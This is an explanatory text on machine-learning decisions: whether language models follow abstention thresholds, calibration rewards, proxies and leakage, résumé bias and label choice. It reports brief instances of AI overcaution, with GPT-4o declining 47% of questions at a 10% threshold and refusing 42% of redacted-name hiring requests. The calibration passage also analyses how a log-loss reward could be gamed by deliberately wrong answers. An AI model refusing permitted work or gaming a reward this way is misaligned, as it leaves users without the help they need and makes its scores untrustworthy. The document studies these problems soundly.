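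A rate of 93% also leaves little room to rise, so the flatness could partly be a ceiling effect. But without the line, the rate had plenty of room to rise and still did not. In four other open models, which declined between 38% and 66% of questions with the line in place, the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points.

Individual decisions were inconsistent too. A model that has a fixed estimate for each question and follows the rule would never decline a question at one threshold but answer it at a higher one. Without the "I abstain" line, the 12 models did this on 13.5% of questions on average, and the released OLMo 3 model on 40%. Noise in the decisions may explain some of these reversals, and the stated threshold may have changed a model's estimates.

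### Supplying the probability

A model can fail to follow a threshold $t$ because it has no good estimate of its chance of being right or because it does not compare the estimate with the threshold. To separate these failures, Moon supplied the estimate. For each of 50 questions, Moon showed the model its own earlier answer, a stated probability that this answer was correct, and the threshold, then asked it whether to give the answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, for example, the model should give the answer if $t$ is 0.5 and abstain if $t$ is 0.9.

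Let $G(c,t)$ be the probability that the model chooses to give the answer when the stated probability is $c$ percent. Moon's measure of responsiveness is

$$E = \underset{c\,\in\,\{60,70,80,85\}}{\text{mean}}\big[G(c,0.5)-G(c,0.9)\big]\;-\underset{c\,\in\,\{20,40,95\}}{\text{mean}}\big[G(c,0.5)-G(c,0.9)\big]$$

The first average covers cases where the right action depends on the threshold, and the second covers the rest. A model scores 1 if it follows the rule exactly and 0 if it ignores the threshold. The 12 models averaged 0.037.

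A model also scores lower on this measure if it responds gradually instead of switching at the threshold. But the switching points were wrong too. When the threshold rose by 0.40, the probability at which the OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 models switched rose by only 0.07 to 0.31, and for the Tulu 3 models it fell. Some models weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the number in the prompt, so for them the test does not fully isolate the comparison. When Moon removed the question and answer and posed the problem in the abstract, the average rose to 0.182.

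Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 (also 14 billion parameters), did better at this task, scoring 0.46 and 0.31 on 20 questions each. But with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points, respectively. They could apply a threshold to a number in the prompt, but hardly applied one when they had to judge their own answers.

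### Frontier models

Larger models respond more to a stated threshold. Moon reports results that Kalai and colleagues published in 2026 for four frontier models, on 4,326 factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. All four declined more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. On the scale where declining everything scores 0, they scored:

| Model | $t$ = 0.75 | $t$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
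| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |

At a threshold of 0.75, Gemini 3 Pro nearly broke even. At 0.9, each wrong answer loses nine points, and every model lost more than a point per question. These models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so the figures may not describe current models. Models can also be too cautious. In another experiment that Moon cites, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%.

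Models can also score above zero without special training. In Moon's tests, the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored +0.33 with the rule alone at 0.75, while the released 7-billion-parameter version scored −0.80.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

Language models carry information about whether they can answer a question. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of the strongest first tokens for an answer and for a refusal such as "I don't know", before the model had written anything. In ten models, a higher score for the answer was a fairly good sign that the question was answerable, but the models still leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. A small classifier that read the internal components behind this choice made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own preference did.

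This suggests treating the language model as the clinic treats its classifier, using it to produce a number and letting other software make the decision. Moon showed each model a question with its own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and read the probability that the model gave to the option "True". These raw probabilities were unreliable, and applying a threshold of 0.75 to them did worse than declining every question. Moon therefore used graded answers to fit a curve that converts each raw probability into the share of such answers that were correct, and applied the threshold to that share.

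This procedure can never answer more questions at a higher threshold. The table compares it with the "I abstain" line. The last column uses the scale on which declining earns $t$ points:

| $t$ | Answered: line | Answered: external | Correct: line | Correct: external | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% | 0.067 |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% | 0.006 |

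The gain at 0.5 is clear and held in all 12 models. It probably comes from answering more questions, not from better choices about which ones to answer, because when Moon made the two methods answer the same number of questions, they were about equally good at picking out correct answers. At 0.75 the gain could be zero, and at 0.9 it is very small.

For the table, Moon fitted the curve on questions from the same two collections as the test questions. With a curve fitted on TriviaQA alone and a threshold of 0.75, the procedure answered 29% of PopQA questions and got fewer than three quarters of those right. It scored lower than declining every question would have, and 0.071 lower than the "I abstain" line. With a curve fitted on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, the procedure was too cautious but still beat the line by 0.104 at a threshold of 0.5. A builder who cannot tell how new questions differ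 from the graded ones does not know whether the procedure will be too lenient or too cautious.

The external threshold also needs graded answers, and it adds a query for every response. For the released OLMo 3 model, 100 graded answers were too few to do better, on average, than declining every question at 0.75, but 200 were enough.

### Training with the threshold in the prompt

If models ignore a stated threshold without training, a builder can try to train them to follow it. Wu, Liu and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026). For each problem, they drew a random threshold between 0 and 1, put it in the prompt, and rewarded the model using the scoring rule above. In these preliminary runs, the refusal rate barely depended on the threshold,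 and the model declined too often even at $t = 0$, where it should always answer.

Moon instead used supervised fine-tuning, training the released OLMo 3 model on examples that showed when to answer and when to decline at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it had not seen in training. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but this rose to more than 90% when Moon also asked it to keep the reply to a few words. In a run with four training thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, but asking for a short reply undid the effect of that training too.

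Not every model fails in these ways. Qwen2.5-7B's score at the unseen threshold of 0.75 rose from −0.054 to +0.088 after the two-threshold training, though this result comes from a single training run and 500 test questions.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Another approach is to train the model to write down its confidence and leave the threshold to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, discusses how uncertain it is and ends with a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $v = 1$ for a correct answer and $v = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

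$$R = v - (q-v)^2$$

The first term is the usual reward for correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score. A wrong answer earns −1 at full confidence and 0 at zero confidence, and a correct answer earns 1 at full confidence.

It may seem that a model could exploit the second term by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting zero confidence, which makes the Brier score perfect. For an answer that is right with probability $p$, however, the expected reward is

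$$p - \big[(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)\big] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The expected score is highest when the model's reported confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that its answer is right. That score is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. With honest confidence reports, an answer with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.09 on average, and a deliberately wrong one scores 0.

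The logarithmic loss would not work here, although it is also a proper scoring rule. With an honest report, the expected reward would be

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.3$ this is −0.31, which is less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence. The deliberately wrong answer scores better whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. Making correctness worth 5 points instead of 1 lowers this threshold to about 2%, but no finite weight removes the problem, because the loss rises infinitely steeply with $p$ near zero. Damani and colleagues show that any bounded proper scoring rule avoids it if correctness has enough weight.

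The RLCR reward also follows from the penalty scheme. Wu and colleagues rescaled the scores so that a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and declining $2t-1$, which leaves the best decision at each threshold unchanged. If the model states a confidence $q$ and software declines for it whenever $q$ is below $t$, the average reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

$$\int_0^q (2v-1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2qv - q^2 = v-(q-v)^2$$

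Training on the Brier score is equivalent to training for all confidence thresholds at once, with equal weight on each. A builder who cares mainly about strict thresholds can give those more weight, which produces a different proper scoring rule.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions about trivia, science, mathematics and common sense:

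| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the task it was trained on, RLCR lost about one point of accuracy and nearly eliminated the calibration error. Asking the model to discuss its uncertainty was not the main reason, since the same request reduced the error of the model trained only for correctness from 0.37 to just 0.34.

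On the other sets, the average error was 0.21, less than half that of the correctness-only model but still large for a user who wants to act at a threshold of 0.75. When the stated confidence was wrong, it was often too high. When the researchers sampled several answers to one question, at most one of which could be right, the stated confidences often added up to more than 1.

After training on mathematics, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.10 on mathematics problems and 0.25 on other tasks. The model trained only for correctness had errors of 0.26 and 0.49. The separate classifier matched RLCR's calibration error on mathematics and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it requires a second model of the same size.

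Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on such rewards. They report that on BeyondAIME, a hard mathematics test, declining to answer some questions improved the model's ratio of correct to wrong answers more than it improved GPT-5's. Without further training, the model's calibration error on SimpleQA was about as low as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it answered far fewer questions correctly. A model can therefore be well calibrated without being large or highly accurate.

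### One fixed penalty or one fixed decision

The difficulty may come from using one model for every threshold. Moon cites experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), who trained separate models for different penalties. At high penalties, these models outperformed an external threshold, while a single model that received the penalty as an input responded to it only weakly. When an application has one known, stable error cost, building that cost into the reward may therefore work better, though changing the cost requires retraining.

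A builder can also restrict the output. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the Brazilian software company Softplan that reads a document and answers fixed types of question about it, such as which office should handle a letter from a court. The model returns a probability for each option, including "none of these", rather than text, and passes uncertain cases to a person.

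Because the possible answers form a closed list and the training examples have labels, the builders can minimize proper scoring rules directly, without reinforcement learning. They use the logarithmic loss together with a quadratic score such as the Brier score. There is no danger of deliberately wrong answers, because the model reports a probability for every option and does not choose a separate answer. The builders then use held-out data to adjust the probabilities and set the thresholds, much as the clinic would. The model is a pretrained text encoder with about 110 million trained parameters in its main body, and it can read descriptions of offices that were not in its training data.

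Prompted language models can choose differently when the options are reordered. The design also avoids this problem, because the options cannot influence each other while the model reads them. Reordering them changed the outputs only by rounding error. Antunes and colleagues cite an independent comparison in which classifiers fine-tuned for each task were the most accurate on almost every labeled benchmark, ahead of general-purpose decision models.

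The evidence for Softplan's own model is still limited. A first version trained on real legal documents agreed with the language model already in use on 91% of held-out documents, but this doesn't measure its accuracy. The thresholds come from synthetic documents, and Antunes and colleagues acknowledge that formal guarantees on the error rate would need calibration data that resembles real documents.

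## Input features and what a model was allowed to use

A classical model can use only the columns its builder supplies, whichever loss function the builder minimizes. Feature engineering is the work of choosing those columns and preparing their contents.

### Choosing, transforming and binning columns

Many features are calculated from other numbers. Logistic regression cannot divide one column by another, so a lender who thinks the ratio of debt to income matters has to compute it and add it to the table. Replacing income with its logarithm makes a rise from $20,000 to $40,000 change the score as much as a rise from $100,000 to $200,000.

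Binning replaces a number with the range it falls in. In a 1990s project on pneumonia, medical experts divided age into ten ranges, from 18–39 and 40–54 up to 89 and over. A model trained on these ranges has to give the same prediction for a 40-year-old and a 54-year-old who are otherwise alike. It can also give each range its own weight, so the predicted risk doesn't have to follow a straight line with age.

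In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues later measured how binning affected performance on the same data. The AUC of one of their models fell by about 0.01 when they gave it the experts' ranges instead of exact values. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

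Someone also has to decide how to record missing values. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as 0, meaning that the rate was assumed normal or not measured. The table contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, so no model could learn from it how risk varies within that range.

### What deleting a column guarantees

If we delete a column $a$ and train a model on the remaining columns $z$, the model is a function $f(z)$, so two people with the same $z$ get the same output, whatever their values of $a$. This holds for every input and every family of functions, and we don't need a test set to establish it. Unlike Hoeffding's margin, it does not require new cases to resemble old ones.

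But people with different values of $a$ usually differ in $z$ as well. Suppose a lender has records on 1,000 borrowers, half from group A and half from group B. Within each group, the default rate is the same in both parts of town:

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 450 people, 45 defaults | 50 people, 5 defaults |
| Group B | 50 people, 15 defaults | 450 people, 135 defaults |
| Both groups | 12% default | 28% default |

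A model with both columns would predict 10% for everyone in group A and 30% for everyone in group B, and would ignore the part of town. If the lender deletes the group column and retrains, the best prediction becomes 12% in the north and 28% in the south. The average prediction is then 13.6% for group A and 26.4% for group B, so nearly two thirds of the original gap remains. If the lender refuses everyone whose prediction is above 20%, it refuses 90% of group B and 10% of group A.

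Location has become a proxy, a variable that carries information about the one left out. It was useless while the group column was present, and deleting that column gave it a weight. In a linear model, if a feature has weight $b$ and the deleted column has weight $c$, the feature's weight after retraining is

$$b' = b + c\,d$$

where $d$ is the average change in the deleted column for each unit of the feature. Here $b$ is 0, $c$ is 0.20 and $d$ is 0.80, because the share of group B rises from 10% in the north to 90% in the south. The new weight is 0.16, the difference between 12% and 28%. The deletion also hurts the 50 people from group A who live in the south, whose predicted risk rises from 10% to 28%.

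Several columns can together reveal group membership even if none is a strong proxy alone, so a builder who checks them one by one could find nothing alarming. If three columns each indicate the right group 80% of the time and make their errors independently, a majority vote among them is right about 90% of the time. With seven such columns, that rises to about 97%.

### The pneumonia models of the 1990s

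The pneumonia project aimed to predict which patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997) compares eight methods, each trained on 9,847 patients and tested on another 4,352. Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, though on another the difference was only about 0.02.

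Another method produced readable rules, and one rule it learned was that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls asking the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern in the data was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that classified them as low-risk might have led doctors to send them home without the care that had kept them alive.

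Nobody had seen this rule inside the neural network, but the team inferred that the network had learned it too, since it had trained on the same kind of data and was more accurate. They knew they could repair it by retraining without the asthma patients, deleting the asthma column, or relabeling every asthma patient in the training data as a death.

They still decided not to use the network, because they could not tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received more aggressive treatment, and the network might then have recommended sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight they could see and change to zero or a positive number.

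### Editing a term instead of deleting a column

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of these datasets with a model that was nearly as easy to read and more accurate. A generalized additive model replaces each weight in a logistic regression with a curve. Their version, the GA2M, also includes some pairs of features:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

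Here $p$ is the probability of death and $\beta_0$ sets the baseline. Each $f_j$ is a curve a doctor can view on a graph, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for two features. The training program first fits the single-feature curves using many small decision trees. It then ranks the pairs of features by how well they explain the remaining error and keeps the best ones, which for pneumonia were 10 of 1,035 pairs.

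The data covered 14,199 patients with 46 features, and 10.9% of the patients had died. Caruana and colleagues also trained models to predict which patients would return to a hospital within 30 days of discharge, using 195,901 patients for training, 100,823 for testing and 3,956 features. The AUCs on the test data were:

| Method | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
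| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, no pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The differences on pneumonia are small, but a readable model did at least as well as the unreadable ones.

The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a graph that a doctor could edit. Suppose the term is −0.5 for patients with asthma, and everything else about one such patient adds up to −2.2. The total, −2.7, gives a 6.3% probability of death. Setting the term to zero for patients with asthma raises this patient's probability to 10.0%, and setting it to +0.5 raises it to 15.4%. Predictions for patients without asthma don't change. A neural network has no separate term for asthma, because asthma acts through weights that also carry the effects of other features.

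The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The 1990s team had not noticed either pattern, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. Curves can also reveal plain errors, such as an apparent drop in risk above age 100, where there were very few patients. A builder can correct that error by restricting the curve's shape.

Caruana advises against deleting suspicious columns before training. If the builder deletes asthma and retrains, columns such as wheezing and chronic lung disease can take over part of its effect, as the part of town did for the lender. If asthma stays in during training, more of the effect collects in a term that the builder can remove afterward. Caruana recommends the same approach for race and gender.

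Editing a feature's own term may not change its whole effect, because part of that effect can sit in the terms for pairs of features. The slides in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (Caruana, 2017) show how all of it can move there without changing any prediction, so an editor has to check every term that includes the feature. A doctor also has to estimate the right value for the edited term, because hospitals did not experiment with sending asthma patients home and the data therefore cannot supply it.

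### Right for an insurer, wrong for a doctor

The unedited model correctly estimates the chance that a patient with asthma dies given the care such patients usually receive. An insurer that sets prices or reserves money for future treatment needs this number, and editing the asthma term would make the insurer's forecasts worse. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient instead needs the chance of death if the patient goes home. Caruana concludes that whether such a model is correct depends on its use.

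A held-out test cannot resolve this question, because the test patients received the same aggressive care as the training patients. Caruana points out in the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the unedited model scores well partly because it rates asthma patients as low-risk. The test result would hold for new patients only while doctors kept treating them as before, but the model was meant to change how doctors treated them.

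### When a feature contains the answer

The lender's column for money recovered after a default is an example of leakage, which makes a model look better than it is. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reports of leakage from 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. The kinds of leakage it covers include faulty splits between training and test data and the use of features that the model should not have had.

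One model was built to predict who would develop high blood pressure within the next year. It was tested properly, on data from a later year, and reached an AUC of 0.870. *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning* (Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos, 2021) found that five of the model's six most important features were common drugs for high blood pressure. The model may have been identifying people who already had the condition but whose records did not yet include the diagnosis. Unlike the lender's column, these features were available on the day of the prediction, but a doctor who can see the prescription does not need the model.

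The three critics showed how large such an effect can be by predicting which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care. Their model had an AUC of 0.76 when the data included a column for mechanical ventilation, which usually begins after admission to intensive care. Without that column, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the share of positive predictions that were correct fell from 49% to 17%.

Leakage can persist in widely used products. The first Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted, used antibiotics as predictors, although doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the possible reasons for the model's poor results outside Epic. At four health systems, the first model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84,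 while a revised version's ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The revision also changed the type of model and added tuning on each hospital's own data, so the antibiotics may explain only part of the difference.

Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues argue that no statistical method can detect leakage, because finding it requires knowing how each column was created. If the columns are named, an expert can at least go through them and ask when each one was filled in.

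### Why text has no column to delete

A builder can delete a name from a résumé before a language model reads it, but a sports team, a volunteer job or the choice of adjectives may also reveal the applicant's gender. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes a résumé-ranking model at Amazon, reported in 2018, that had learned to mark down résumés with the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". A builder can delete that word too, but there is no complete list of such words.

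Language models are good at combining these clues. *SPARC* (2026) cites experiments by Staab and colleagues (2024) on 520 real Reddit profiles, which showed that pretrained models can infer personal attributes from text they haven't memorized. In *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), a system built on a language model inferred attributes correctly 86.7% of the time on SynthPAI, a benchmark of artificial Reddit-style comments covering eight attributes. The system also identified supporting posts for over 98% of its predictions, which might let a privacy tool rewrite only the posts that reveal personal attributes.

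Real conversations are a harder test. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated facts such as their age, gender or religion, and asked Llama-3.3-70B, a model with openly available weights, to infer three attributes from the rest. The scores are F1, averaged over the possible answers and weighted by how common each one was:

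| Attribute | Always guessing the most common answer | Boosted trees | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Country was probably the easiest attribute to infer because the messages still contained Portuguese, local slang and currencies. The model needed only the first 5% of the history for at least half of the users whose gender or country it eventually got right. Stronger models may do better, since larger models in *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) generally inferred attributes more accurately than smaller ones from the same family, with some exceptions across families.

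The mistakes followed stereotypes. Llama failed to identify half of the women as women, often because they had asked about technical subjects, and it placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. If guesses like these influence a decision, the model may treat a female programmer as a man even if any explicit statement of her gender has been deleted.

### Whether removing names changes decisions

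A model that can infer an applicant's gender when asked may not use it when judging the applicant. Researchers test whether it does by changing the gender clues in otherwise identical résumés.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, showing each résumé under twelve male and twelve female names. Female names raised the overall score by an average of 0.16 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Telling the models to disregard name and gender reduced this gap by only 0.02 points, which could be due to chance, though the researchers tried only one wording of the instruction.

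Replacing the name with a neutral marker removed almost the whole gap in four of the models. This result was certain in advance because the prompts differed only in the name. The deletion guarantee therefore applies to text as well. The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the requests with redacted names, so the researchers could not evaluate it.

Real résumés differ in more than the name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of eight combinations of ethnicity and gender. Gemini 3 Flash inferred ethnicity almost perfectly from languages alone. For gender, weak proxies added up, much as in the majority vote. The model's F1 rose from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.77 when activities were added, then to 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

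The additions also affected hiring decisions. Eighteen models each compared résumés that had the extra details with the same résumés without them. On average, the win rates of the best- and worst-treated groups differed by 6.5 percentage points. Résumés with details typical of Chinese men did best. Asking the models to explain their choices did not reliably help.

A robotics club could be evidence of an applicant's skills, so Tan and colleagues also tested résumés that differed only in the stated language, for jobs that did not require a particular one. All four models picked the Chinese-associated version most often. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so the results measure how easily such details can sway a model, not how much discrimination occurs in practice.

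*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of a gap would remain after ordinary redaction, using 2,484 résumés and five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Each résumé had male and female versions that differed in name, title, pronouns and descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The models estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions.

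Keita and colleagues varied the wording of 300 of the résumés separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where these identifiers had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. Redacting names would leave the part due to wording in place. The researchers assigned the adjectives by stereotype, so the wording probably differs less between the résumés of real men and women.

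The direction of the gap also varies, so a builder cannot correct for gender with one fixed adjustment. The Japanese study found higher scores for women, while Keita and colleagues, using different models, languages and questions, found higher salaries for men.

Deleting more text would weaken the proxies, but it may also remove accurate descriptions of the applicant, such as the word "decisive". A builder can restore separate input columns by using one model to extract named fields, such as years of experience, and passing only those to a second model. The second model then cannot directly use any field the builder deletes, but the first still receives the whole résumé, and the values it extracts may depend on the applicant's name.

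## Labels and the choice of what to predict

The builder also has to decide what the model should predict from the columns. The first step is to pick a quantity to stand for the goal. A hospital that wants to find the patients who most need extra care has no column for "need", but it does have diagnoses, hospital stays and bills. Someone then has to record the chosen quantity for each case, and a doctor, a billing office and a crowd worker may record it differently.

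### Cost as a label for illness

Many American health systems run programs that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because places are expensive, health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one of the most widely used tools.

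The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, to predict their total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified for the program automatically, and doctors considered anyone above the 55th.

Most outside auditors see only a product's outputs. Obermeyer and colleagues also had the inputs and label of the product they audited, along with later health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They could therefore compare Black and White patients with the same score on both their later costs and how ill they were.

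The software predicted cost well, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia.

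The two results are consistent because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work and child care, and to differences in how doctors treat Black patients and how much those patients trust doctors. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

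To measure the disparity, the researchers simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. A retrained model would not necessarily reach that figure, because the simulation used patients' actual later health, which is not available when a model makes its predictions.

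They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, with the same features and method but different labels. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, using data held out from training. "Avoidable cost" covers emergency visits and hospital stays:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
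|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are defensible. The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first row and the last, though a builder who looked only at the middle columns might think the choice of label mattered little.

Doctors made the final decisions for most patients, but they corrected little of the disparity. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from a random choice among patients with the same scores.

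The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data, which covered 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the features and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

An ordinary held-out test could not have found this problem because it would have compared the predictions with cost. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes that a biased label cannot be detected from the labeled data alone, though a second measure of the same goal can sometimes reveal it. Here, the second measure was the count of chronic conditions, which is also imperfect because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions. *Tackling algorithmic bias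 and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, asks dataset builders to document who chose the labels and how, and to identify proxies such as cost.

### How the question changes the answer

When people supply the labels, the wording of the question matters too. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four sets of rules: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. One group of participants answered factual questions about each item, such as whether a meal was high in sugar. The researchers counted a violation if a participant reported any feature that the rule prohibited. Another group read the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it. Each set of rules had 2,000 items, and 20 people from each group assessed each item.

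The factual questions led to more recorded violations than direct judgments did under all four sets of rules. The difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. It remained when the researchers told people answering the factual questions what the judgment was for. Models trained on the factual labels also predicted more violations than people who judged the rule directly.

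To automate a judgment, a builder needs labels from people who were making that judgment. These labels reflect the labelers' own standards, which was also a problem with a welfare model in Amsterdam.

### Guidelines and agreement

*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes the usual way of controlling label quality. Dataset builders write guidelines, ask two or more annotators to label the same sample independently, and measure how often the annotators agree. If agreement is too low, the builders revise the task or the guidelines and try again. Once it is high enough, a single annotator usually labels each remaining item.

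The percentage of agreement can mislead when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters label 200 scans:

| | Second rater: positive | Second rater: negative |
|---|---|---|
| First rater: positive | 15 | 15 |
| First rater: negative | 15 | 155 |

They agree on 170 scans, or 85%. But of the 45 scans that at least one of them marked positive, they agree on only 15. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by comparing the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

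$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Each rater marks 15% of the scans positive. If they did so at random, they would agree on 0.15² + 0.85² = 74.5% of the scans. They actually agree on 85%, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.745)/(1 − 0.745), or about 0.41. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

But kappa can be misleadingly low. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how models use what they know about a user's preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of test items and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but their kappa was 0, because chance agreement was also 99.5%. Careful raters can score poorly for the same reason. If 95% of the scans are negative and two raters each classify 90% of the positive scans and 90% of the negative scans correctly, with independent errors, their kappa is only about 0.25.

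Neither number measures accuracy. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two annotators who make the same mistake still agree, and that two who always gave the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question would have a kappa of 1.

### Estimating each annotator's errors

A majority vote among several annotators gives everyone the same weight, even if some are careless. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates when the true answers are unknown. Their setting was medical records, where several doctors may take different histories from the same patient.

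The model assumes that a share $\pi_k$ of the items belongs to category $k$, and that annotator $j$ gives the label $l$ to an item from category $k$ with probability $\theta_j(k \to l)$. If $y_j$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave to an item, the probability of each possible true category is

$$P(k \mid y) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_j \theta_j(k \to y_j)$$

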